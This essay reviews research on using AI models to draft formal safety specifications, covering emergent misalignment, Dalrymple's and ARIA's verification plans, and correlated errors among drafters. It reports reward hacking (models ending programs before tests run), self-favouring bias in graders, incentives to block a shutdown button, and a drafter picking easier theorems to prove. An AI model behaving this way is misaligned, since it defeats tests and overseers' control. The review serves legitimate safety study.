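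In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tests during training also became misaligned in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied this on a smaller scale, using 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that honest solutions failed. Models could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. The researchers also trained a model beforehand on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented such cheating as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not prevent the misalignment.

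This is the fine-tuning result most relevant to drafting. A company that rewards a drafting model for successful proofs gives it a similar incentive to weaken the specification. The misalignment studies suggest that the damage might spread beyond proofs, perhaps to how the model treats the people a clause protects, but nobody has measured this in drafts.

Newer studies suggest that these effects are limited. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, and more misalignment in larger ones (a correlation of 0.67 with size). Stopping training early avoided it in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and found no clear relationship with size. It used only one training run per combination of model and dataset, so some of the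 variation may be due to chance.

However, the studies don't suggest that good initial values protect a model from harmful fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four versions of a model that differed in what they had read about AI during pretraining, the first stage of training. The versions behaved differently at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that safety training made no meaningful difference for GPT-4o either.

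In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effects also varied from question to question, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted where they would appear. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, two models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed. A low average rate of misalignment in a chat test therefore doesn't rule out a large shift in the few judgements a particular specification depends on.

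*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that, across five models, how often a trained trait appeared within its training topic predicted how often it appeared elsewhere. The relationship also held fairly well for models left out of the calculation, though better for flattery (a median R² of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect prediction) than for unsafe behaviour (0.67). If drafting followed the same pattern, a developer could estimate the effect on drafts from behaviour in chats, but writing a formula may not be like chatting about another topic.

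### Why a translator may differ from an adviser

Most of these experiments asked models for opinions, advice or judgements, but a drafter has to report what someone else's words mean. A model that would advise a man to hand over his car keys might still formalize "never take anything from its owner" exactly as written.

There is some evidence that a model's behaviour depends on its role. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained models under a prompt that set up a role, such as a playful mentor, and measured how far the new habits spread outside it. For some roles, the habits stayed largely within the role. They spread much further when the researchers first trained the role to resemble the model's default persona. Under the mentor prompt, the gap between rates of cheating on tests inside and outside the role fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero.

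This suggests that values trained into the chat assistant may reach the drafts only to the extent that the model treats the role of "formal translator" as a version of that assistant. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers trained habits within special roles, whereas a drafter's values mostly come from training as a general assistant. In Anthropic's study of cheating, safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chats, but misalignment persisted in agent tasks. A model's good answers as an adviser are therefore weak evidence that its drafts will be good.

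Explicit instructions are another reason to expect less of a model's values to carry over into its drafts. He et al. tested twelve, including "read the rule narrowly" and "read it broadly", on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. On all five, the judges disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no instruction. But the best instruction differed by rule, and only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Because these were the most disputed rules, instructions may help less with ordinary ones.

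Instructions to be fair work only some of the time. Betley and colleagues gave coding agents a file of answers and asked them to choose the best ones. One model had written all the answers, but the file credited them to different models. The agents favoured answers credited to stronger models and, in most tests, to models from their own developer. Telling the agents to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both, because the agents no longer saw the model names.

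Testers can hide a name from a drafter, but they can't hide the people a safety requirement is meant to protect. To formalize "never supply water that harms people," for example, the drafter has to consider who could be harmed.

Another experiment in the study shows how much discretion a rule must remove to keep a model's preferences out of its choices. Models had to choose at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's choices correlated strongly with its stated preferences (0.82). Access to a clock, which it could have used as a source of random numbers, lowered the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often read the time before deciding which activity it would select. A coin-flipping tool, where heads naturally stands for the first option, lowered it to 0.14.

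An instruction such as "harm means a bodily injury that needs medical treatment" settles the meaning of "harm" before the drafter considers any consequences. "Interpret harm sensibly" leaves the drafter to choose a meaning, and its own values could influence that choice. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) reports that four models handled the same ethical instructions in four distinct ways, so one wording may not have the same effect on every drafter. People can also only write precise instructions for gaps they know about.

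Drafts are easier to test than advice because they are short and repeatable. Someone can ask a model for the same clause a hundred times and have a solver compare the results, which isn't possible with a hundred career recommendations. This makes the effect of the model's values easier to find, but it doesn't make those values any less likely to matter.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

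The decisive experiment would compare drafters that differ only in their value training. Researchers would start from one open-weight model and fine-tune some copies to favour protecting people over respecting their choices, others to favour the reverse, and a third group on unrelated text of the same length. Each kind of training needs several runs, perhaps five, because results vary by chance from run to run. The copies must also score equally well on formalization tasks that involve no moral question, such as the one about removing duplicates from a list. Otherwise their drafts might differ only because the training damaged some copies' skills.

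Each copy would then formalize the same 80 requirements 20 times. Half of the requirements would involve the trained value, and the others, such as a speed limit for a robot arm, would not. With 15 copies, that makes 24,000 drafts. Solvers can do most of the comparing, and cost shouldn't be a major obstacle, since Vernie and Grabmair needed only about five million tokens (word fragments that a model reads or writes) for their whole study.

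Suppose the requirement is "the robot must keep the people in the house from harm", and the researchers supply four variables. Let t mean that the robot takes a man's car keys, d that he is drunk, a that he is about to drive, and o that he objects. One copy writes draft P and another writes draft Q:

P: □ (t → (d ∧ a))

Q: □ (t → ¬o)

P lets the robot take the keys only from a drunk man who is about to drive, and Q only if he doesn't object. The solver finds three minimal patterns on which they disagree:

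- t, d, a and o are all true. The man is drunk, about to drive and objecting, and the robot takes the keys. P accepts this and Q rejects it.
- t is true, but d and o are false. The man is sober and doesn't mind, and the robot takes his keys, say to hang them on their hook. Q accepts this and P rejects it.
- t is true, but a and o are false. The man isn't about to drive and doesn't mind. Again Q accepts this and P rejects it.

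The first pattern looks like a conflict of values. The other two almost certainly come from an oversight in P, since nobody wanted to forbid the robot from tidying up. A count of disagreements would mix all three patterns, so the researchers have to sort them.

Researchers sort the scenarios mainly by two checks. They first ask a group of people who see only the requirement and the scenario what the requirement demands, which shows whether the text settles the case. They then check whether drafts by differently trained copies of the model lead to different verdicts on it.

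| | Verdicts change with the value training | Verdicts don't change |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what the text demands | The value overrides the text | Ordinary error |
| People disagree | The value fills the gap | Ambiguity, which the copies settle by chance or by a shared habit |

The top-left case would be the most worrying, because clearer requirements would not prevent it. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) could help find cases in the bottom row. Its method produces a formula, the ambiguity residue, that describes exactly the situations a vague sentence leaves open. The researchers could then have their readers review those situations and a sample of the others. They would also need to check each story against its formula, because a model may change the facts when it retells them.

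If two groups of copies are equally likely to accept the objecting man's case and each writes 100 drafts for a requirement, their acceptance rates could still differ by about 14 percentage points by chance. The real margin is wider because drafts from the same copy tend to resemble each other. The best baseline is therefore the difference between copies that had the same value training but came from separate runs.

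To test the case against carry-over, the researchers would also ask each copy to advise on what the robot should do in each scenario. If the copies gave opposite advice but wrote equivalent drafts, the translator argument would be right for these values. The researchers would then repeat the drafting with a precise instruction about how to read the requirement. If the differences between the drafts vanished, precise instructions would be enough to prevent carry-over in the cases that people had thought to cover.

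A positive result would still not show that any company's model slants its drafts, because fine-tuning on a single value is cruder than ordinary training. The test would also miss values that affect which variables a model chooses, because the list is fixed. A copy that would not have thought of objections on its own can't leave them out if the researchers have supplied the variable o. The researchers would need a second round in which the copies choose their own variables. They would then have to rely on a model, as Vernie and Grabmair did, to decide which variables mean the same thing.

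## Deciding which requirements can be left to an AI drafter

The most direct way around the drafting problem is to have the model draft only requirements that need little judgement about values, while people write the disputed ones. If a clause means the same thing to everybody, a model that misreads people or favours one outcome has little room to distort it.

Requirements fall into roughly three groups. Settled properties have one accepted technical meaning. For example, memory safety means that a program never reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved, and access control means that only listed people can do listed things. Conservative limits, such as staying inside a known region or stopping at a set time, are used in place of safety itself because they are easier to check. Open terms, such as harm and manipulation, mean different things depending on the situation and who is judging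 it.

| Group | Household robot | Water plant | What people still have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled property | Only people on the list can open the medicine cabinet | Only staff with a valid login can change the chlorine dose | The list |
| Conservative limit | The robot stays on the ground floor and stops at 10 p.m. | The dose stays within the range of the past five years | The limit, and a reason to think that everything inside it is safe |
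| Open term | The robot never manipulates anyone | The water never harms anyone | The meaning of the word |

Real requirements often mix parts whose meaning is settled with parts that need a value judgment. "The robot must not give medicine to anyone who shouldn't have it" calls for a lock, a list of who may have the medicine, and a decision about what "shouldn't" means. An AI drafter can write the rule for the lock, but the parents of a fifteen-year-old with asthma should decide whether she goes on the list. One way to sort the parts is to ask people who disagree about most things to judge a few awkward cases. If they always agree about a part, its meaning is probably settled.

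### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, showed how much a model can do when the properties to be proved are already settled. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Processors run compiled code directly, so the proofs don't rely on a compiler having translated the source code correctly.

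According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions, which are conditions that programmers write into the code and expect always to hold. If P is the compiled program and x is an input, the property is

∀x (size(x) < 64 MB → P ends normally on x)

where ∀x means "for every input x". Nobody could check this by trying the inputs one at a time, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

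The requirement existed before the project, because programmers had already written fuzz tests for these libraries. Fuzz tests feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes, and Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs them on open-source software. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the small programs through which a fuzz test passes its input to a library. EconoTimes credits Anthropic with turning the tests into formal properties, while RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* credits Claude. Who wrote the properties matters less here than it would for a household robot, because the tests had already determined most of the content and the properties share one basic form.

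Rocq's kernel, a small core program that accepts or rejects each proof step, checked the proofs. Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for the project, according to Keles (2026) in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, so people would have struggled to check them. But people still have to trust the properties being proved and the models of the processor and the operating system. EconoTimes mentions no human review of these, though one may have taken place. Anthropic is publishing some of the proofs, the specifications of programs it couldn't prove, and components that others have to trust. It has also invited independent checks.

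Anthropic acknowledges that the guarantee has limits. It holds for programs that do one thing at a time and carry all their libraries with them, on a modelled RISC-V processor (an open chip design) with a modelled version of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. It covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof, so the libraries may have other bugs. Claude repaired some of the bugs it found and proved the repaired versions, so the guarantee doesn't cover the original versions of those libraries.

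The property is also weak. An image library that returned "cannot open" for every file would satisfy it, and so would one that turned every photograph upside down, unless an assertion caught the fault. The specification falls far short of what people want from the library, but this is not very dangerous, because few people would mistake "doesn't crash" for "does what I want".

### Where settled properties run out

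Crashing is a fault in almost any program, but many other faults depend on what the program is for. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment on such faults, called logic bugs, which occur when software breaks a rule it should follow. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of four libraries with 21 known logic bugs. In some trials they also told the model the rule, and in others it had to infer the rule from the code.

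With one method, the model argued informally that the code was correct and looked for places where the argument failed. It found 8 of the 21 bugs when it had to infer the rules and all 21 when it knew them. When the model instead reviewed the code as an agent, it found 11 with inferred rules and 20 with known ones. A stated rule also tells the model where to look, which probably explains part of the gap. Some newer models could recall most of the bugs disclosed through 2024 without seeing any code, so memory may have raised the scores for inferred rules. Even so, someone who knows what a program is for should state its purpose, because a model that infers the purpose from faulty code may treat the fault as intended.

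Access control also depends on intent, although it can look settled. The same researchers found a flaw in Caliptra, a security component for chips, that could let the chip run unverified firmware, and a macOS flaw that could let a local user take ownership of certain files. People can recognize both as faults without debating values. But any formula for access control refers to a table of who may do what. If a hospital's table lets every receptionist read psychiatric notes, the verifier will certify a system that shows them the notes.

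Settled properties can also fail because of software outside the proof. In *log who watches the watchers*, kirancodes reports fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a buffer overflow (a memory-safety fault) in the runtime that executes Lean programs. The proof had assumed that the runtime worked, so the error was in the world model rather than the specification.

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in an Inc. Russia report that automating specifications with AI can give developers a false sense of security. Falling verification costs make such automation tempting. According to the same report, an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging service Signal in half a day for under $500, a job that had earlier taken three specialists five months.

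In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize existing software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but deny that such a run shows the code is correct, since the proofs cover only the model and specification that the AI system wrote. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, as do Andronick and Klein, so all four have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary. But their warning fits the experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which some drafts copied a program's mistake instead of following the requirement.

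### The value judgements in Dalrymple's limits

Conservative limits let people ask for more than the absence of crashes without defining everything they care about. They are central to Dalrymple's 2023 plan, which would specify the absence of a catastrophe and a few bounded tasks, though he admitted that even these would be hard to write down. The plan also limits the system through measures such as a bounded score, a shutdown timer and a penalty for departing from the status quo. A drafting model could write formulas for all of these in minutes, but each formula contains at least one number or definition that somebody has to choose.

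If a system earned a point for every litre of clean water, it would always gain by building another reservoir. If its score is instead the probability that a town has clean water all year, the score is bounded at 1. The bound weakens the incentive to expand but doesn't remove it, because the system could still divert a neighbouring town's river to raise the probability from 0.99 to 0.999. Somebody therefore has to decide what probability is good enough. If 200 towns use the same specification at 0.99, people should expect about two failures a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how a failure affects residents and what a safer system would cost them.

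A shutdown timer stops the system at a time that people set in advance. If the system's score counts only what happens before that deadline, running longer doesn't raise it. A shutdown button, by contrast, gives a system pursuing a task a reason to keep people away from the button. Dalrymple preferred timers partly for this reason, and a commenter added that a short deadline also makes a plan less likely to change people's values along the way.

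A system that ignores everything after its deadline may cause problems later. Suppose the water plant's controller has a 30-day deadline. It could skip all maintenance, drain the reservoir, and still get a perfect score, leaving the pumps to fail on day 31. The drafter can add a condition on the final state, for example that the reservoir is at least 80% full and staff can run the plant by hand. Choosing 80% is then a judgment about how much the current users owe the next ones. For a household robot, the drafter also has to decide what happens if time runs out while the robot is carrying someone downstairs.

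The penalty for departing from the status quo can be written as

total = s − λd

where s is the score for the task, d is the distance between what happens and what would have happened if no powerful AI system had acted, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the town has lead pipes in 60 streets, replacing them would raise s by 0.3, and each street the system digs up adds 1 to d. If λ is 0.01, the penalty for replacing all the pipes is 0.6 and the system leaves the lead where it is. If λ is 0.001, the penalty is 0.06 and it replaces them. Whoever picks λ has decided whether children go on drinking lead. The baseline also treats the existing state of affairs as harmless, although the lead was harming people before any AI system arrived.

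Dalrymple also pointed out that a system that loses points whenever the world departs from its forecast has a reason to take control to make events match it. If it predicted that a bakery would stay open, it might prevent the owner from closing it. He therefore wanted the world model to treat human behaviour as highly uncertain, with a wide range of possibilities and no exact probabilities. A plan then has to do well in the worst case, and he expected leaving people alone to be the best way to do that.

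This protection depends on the person who builds the world model. Dalrymple granted that someone could replace the vague model of human behaviour with a detailed one of how nervous systems respond to language. The search might then find plans that work by persuading people. An audit of the specification alone would not reveal the change, because only the world model would be different.

A proposed system that fails the verifier's test stays switched off, which Dalrymple regarded as a much safer failure than letting a dangerous system act. He was replying to a commenter who doubted that anyone could verify a plan in such a large world model. Dalrymple thought valid bounds were possible but might be too loose to justify using the system. Not using it would be acceptable for a new kind of robot, but for a water plant that people already depend on, it could mean keeping old controls that are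 less safe than the ones the verifier rejected.

### How ARIA's programme changed course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began with ambitions close to Dalrymple's and has since moved towards settled properties. The aim in its first thesis, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. By Ammann's retrospective account, the programme was also meant to build a consensus that companies should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers, which let a system act once a proof shows that it meets a specification. Work on mathematical tools, machine learning and applications started in mid-2024. ARIA set aside £18 million to fine-tune models for the machine-learning part.

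In November 2025 ARIA cancelled that part. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains why. Every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, so he thought general models would soon gain most of the necessary skills without special funding. He had come to think he would probably select no team. When ARIA's technology chief asked whether they could stop the selection, Dalrymple quickly agreed.

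ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools, which had been meant for proving the safety of control systems for physical machinery, and widened their purpose to include software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple had in mind a first demonstration, a verified firewall for connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now make over the internet instead of dedicated wires. The choice reflects a need for quick results, since developers learn much sooner whether a firewall works than whether a new way of running a power grid does.

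He also expected AI companies to train their models with the tools. He thought a model would find it harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof must hold in every case. That is true as long as somebody else states the theorem, since a model that also drafts the specification can earn the reward by choosing an easier theorem to prove.

By May 2026 Ammann had taken over as director, and her thesis names cybersecurity as the initial focus. A project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, had already shown that formally verified software, such as the seL4 microkernel, could withstand sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The work is also more urgent because AI systems are making attacks easier. International agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

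Dalrymple and Ammann attribute these changes to the speed of AI progress and the state of international agreement. Neither says that specifications proved too hard to write, so the turn to cybersecurity is not evidence against formalizing harder concepts. But it means the programme, which ends in late 2027, will produce much of its evidence in a field where people already agree on many of the properties to specify.

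Ammann hopes to go further as the tools improve, and her list of possible applications includes water and wastewater plants, robots around people and triage. Her example of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. In triage, "doing nothing" could mean that no one sees the patients, and then a system that turned away every third patient would look like an improvement. If it means that nurses carry on as before, the same system would look terrible. A drafter who wrote only "baseline: no intervention" would leave that decision to whoever built the world model.

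The programme assumes that AI agents can speed up the work without anyone trusting them blindly, but Ammann writes that how much they help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. Her open questions also include whether people should assume that leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

### The objection that narrow guarantees leave general systems unsafe

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the Python testing library Hypothesis, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters claim too much. Speaking only for himself in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues against three hopes: that people can verify AI models directly, that a world model and a specification solve the safety problem, and that verified software can replace AI safety work.

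He points out that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than existing tools for direct verification can usefully handle. Simplifying the proof by assuming exact arithmetic doesn't help, because computers round numbers and the proof may not apply to the rounded ones. Engineers can partly avoid these problems by leaving the neural network unverified. Ammann describes systems that combine a main controller with a monitor and a simple backup, where the proof covers how they behave together. For example, a household robot's network could choose any movement, while a small verified program stopped the arm above a certain force. This works because the monitor can measure force, but a chatbot's monitor would need a way to measure bad advice.

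His second objection is that even with a world model, a specification and a verifier, someone must still show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking what could go wrong and why. His example is a paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, which proposed requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such a proof would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

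In the DNA proposal, "safe for humans" sounds technical but is an open term. A machine could much more easily prove that it never makes a sequence on a list of known dangerous ones. That property is settled and would be useful, but it gives no protection against dangerous sequences that nobody has listed. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is strongest where people want a guarantee of safety for humans and accept the list-based guarantee under the same name.

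He broadly supports using AI to write verified software, as Anthropic and Theorem later did, but denies that it can replace safety work on general systems. Explicit software won't match machine learning at the tasks where machine learning is best, so companies will keep using general models for them and somebody will have to deal with the risks. He also doesn't think people can stay safe by building only tools instead of agents, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by adding a loop of code that asks it which action would be best, has a robot carry out the answer, and repeats.

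The library proofs make general systems a little safer, since verified software has fewer bugs for an AI agent to exploit when it tries to break into a computer. But many harms don't involve a bug. An assistant can draw a lonely man away from his friends while every program involved works exactly as specified.

### Specifications at another level of abstraction

Another proposal is to protect people without mentioning their values, by writing the specification at a different level of abstraction. The level is the kind of thing that the formula refers to. Suppose a man has been drinking and wants to drive, and the robot is standing next to his car keys. A specification could deal with this at four levels:

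- Physical quantities: the arm never presses on a person with more than 50 newtons.
- Actions: the robot never moves an object that is on its owner's list.
- Procedures: before the robot takes anything from someone, it phones a person whom the owner named in advance.
- Values: the robot acts in the man's interest.

A drafter can write the rule about force with almost no judgement, but that rule lets the robot either hide the keys or hand them over. The rule about his interest covers everything that matters but leaves its meaning to whoever interprets it. People who choose a lower-level rule also need a reason to believe it protects what they care about. Changing the level therefore doesn't remove the value judgement, but it may move it into a separate claim, such as "a robot that presses with less than 50 newtons doesn't injure anyone", which doctors can test and dispute.

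Procedural rules have an advantage for open terms because people can often agree on who should decide without agreeing on the decision. One reader of Dalrymple's 2023 list proposed such a rule for AI systems that serve a group. A system of this kind might adopt aims concerning a particular person, such as punishing him for his beliefs, so the reader proposed that every person should have meaningful influence over which aims concerning them the system adopts. The rule governs how the system comes to have its aims without specifying which outcomes are good. The reader admitted that it is badly underspecified and would have many borderline cases, but argued that some designs clearly violate it and that finding these is already useful.

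The borderline cases would be hard for a drafter. A smoking ban concerns smokers and arguably the people who sit next to them, and the rule doesn't settle how much influence each should have. The household procedure is easier to write. The family needs to decide whom the robot phones, how long it waits for an answer and what it does with the keys in the meantime. Those are value judgements, and the man can make all of them while he is sober.

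## Choosing the drafter

Even when people make the disputed value judgements themselves, a model still drafts the rest, and someone has to choose that model. They could choose one no smarter than they are, have several models draft the same requirement, or use a model that never settles on a single interpretation.

### A drafter no smarter than people

Dalrymple wanted people to draft specifications with AI assistants of at most human ability, in the style of cognitive emulation, which the AI company Conjecture proposed in 2023. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* sets the goal of building systems whose abilities stay predictably within the human range, instead of powerful systems that share human values.

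The post gives the example of a program that is good at chess for the same reasons people are. It might notice that its king is exposed and decide to castle, whereas an ordinary engine would compare millions of positions. Each step of the emulation only has to do what the corresponding human step does, without hidden side effects, and the emulation doesn't copy the brain. The builders assemble the system from simpler parts and keep track of any part that works for reasons nobody understands, which Conjecture calls "Magic". The company's web page *Cognitive Emulation* adds that it trains language models for specific, predictable tasks and uses them sparingly.

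Such a drafter should be less able to mislead people, partly because people have long experience with human lies and mistakes. Its reasoning would also be open to inspection. Suppose the draft for the household robot has no clause about locked doors. With an ordinary model, the safety team sees only the text, but with an emulation they might find that the component listing the ways a robot can injure people includes only collisions, burns and falls. They would then know what to repair and which other drafts to recheck.

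Conjecture also expects emotions, values and desires to be largely separable from human-like thinking, so builders could leave most of them out. A drafter that doesn't care whether robots finish their tasks has no reason to write a clause that delays shutdown. However, the post offers no experiment to support this expectation.

The harder question is whether such a drafter would understand people well enough. It has to know that a child who goes stiff and silent may be frightened, even if it doesn't care about the child. People mostly know this by intuition, and Conjecture's term "Magic" also covers human intuition that nobody can explain. The part of the drafter that interprets "hurt" would therefore probably be a black box, and the design tries to keep black boxes to a minimum. If the builders use a language model for that part, the draft again depends on how a language model extends human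 concepts to new cases.

Several commenters on *Cognitive Emulation* also found too little detail to judge the proposal. One said it resembled attempts at AI from before deep learning, which never worked nearly as well. Another pointed out that humans are themselves hard to interpret, easy to mislead and often unethical. A third replied that builders can read and edit every connection in an emulation, reset its memory and rerun it through thousands of test scenarios. That is a good answer for drafting, because a tester can easily repeat the same job. But someone could also run many fast copies of an emulation, and a thousand drafters of ordinary ability can write far more clauses than a safety team can read.

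By 2026 this choice exists mainly in a weaker form. Nobody seems to have published a specification drafted by a cognitive emulation, and ordinary models are already outside the human range in some respects, as the length of Claude's library proofs shows. A developer can still choose a smaller or older language model, but that reduces accuracy, as the first drafts of the Monty sentences showed. Such a model is also a black box, so the developer gets an emulation's weakness without its transparency.

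Using a weaker drafter makes more sense if a stronger model finds the proofs. A proof checker catches the stronger model's mistakes, and the weaker model writes the specification, which no checker can verify. The weaker model will probably make more accidental mistakes, but it should be worse at hiding deliberate ones.

### Combining several drafts

If three models draft the same requirement, the simplest way to combine their drafts is to keep every prohibition. In the notation for the water plant, the combined draft accepts only what all three accept:

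⟦s₁ ∧ s₂ ∧ s₃⟧ = ⟦s₁⟧ ∩ ⟦s₂⟧ ∩ ⟦s₃⟧

If a specification combines the prohibitions written by several models, it permits a harmful behaviour only when every model failed to forbid it. For example, if two models overlook locked doors and a third writes a clause about them, the combined specification forbids the robot to lock anyone in.

The combined draft also contains every needless prohibition. Suppose one model's draft forbids the water plant ever to cut the supply, and another's requires it to close the valve when a solvent enters the river. After a spill, the plant cannot satisfy both clauses, so if the world model includes spills, the verifier will reject every controller.

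Using several drafters helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models misses a necessary clause 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose half of each model's misses are shared, for example because of the same gap in their training data. The shared misses alone leave the clause out of the combined draft 5% of the time, roughly fifty times as often. The remaining independent misses rarely coincide, so they add almost nothing to that figure. Adding seven more drafters with the same shared misses would still leave it at about 5%.

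People could instead keep only the prohibitions that at least two of the three drafts contain. The table compares the two rules, assuming that each model also proposes any given needless prohibition 10% of the time and that the models share those errors to the same degree.

| | Necessary clause missing, errors independent | Needless clause included, errors independent | Necessary clause missing, half shared | Needless clause included, half shared |
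|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drafter | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Keep every prohibition | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| Keep those in two of three drafts | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

When errors are independent, keeping every prohibition removes nearly all the gaps that a majority vote would leave. When half the errors are shared, it removes less than one percentage point more than the vote and lets in over three times as many needless clauses. If there are as many possible needless clauses as necessary ones, keeping everything is worth it only if a missing clause does about 18 times as much damage as a needless one. That may well be true for a robot that could lock a child in a burning house, but it may not be for a water plant, where a needless ban on closing the valve can poison a town.

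Voting also requires matching clauses that mean the same thing across drafts. Vernie and Grabmair needed a model for this step, so a matching error could remove a good clause that two drafters had phrased differently.

### How often errors are shared

Software engineers have long combined independent attempts at the same task. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

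Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults the researchers found occurred in more than one program, and in their preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

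One shared fault resembles the gaps in a safety specification. The program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at any one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the requirements document for the shared faults, because they had rewritten it after an earlier project exposed its ambiguities. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

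Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same requirements document and AI agents as the programmers. The 200 tests were passed by 48 programs in three programming languages. In the million-test run, at least two programs failed on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected. Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake. The programs had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many of them computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

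Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. But the improvement came mostly from outvoting the worst programs. Groups in which two members shared the circle mistake failed up to 419 times, almost as many as a typical program with that mistake.

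Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all five, that share was 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so asking one model to draft first as a cautious lawyer and then as a worried parent may add little. The choice of models mattered more, and the failures of some pairs overlapped far less than those of others.

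The same experiment gives a reason to expect more shared failures in the cases that matter most for drafting, the ones no requirement mentions, because these are often edge cases. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of the pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the share was 71.8%. However, these were programming problems with one correct answer, and most of the models were older or smaller than the best of 2026.

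Evidence from outside programming supports the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected from random guessing. On another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that holds for drafting, three excellent drafters would leave fewer gaps than three mediocre ones, but a larger share of those gaps would be common to all three.

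Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied a task closer to drafting, because the right answer depended on how people understand a sentence. Nine models from seven developers judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were scored against the majority answer of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On about half of those 51 items, the models answered "contradiction" and most people did not. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%.

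A standard formula converts the overlap into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. However many judges with the same correlation join the panel, it can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. In a study with ten other judges, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5. The overlap was larger among the most accurate models, including models from different companies.

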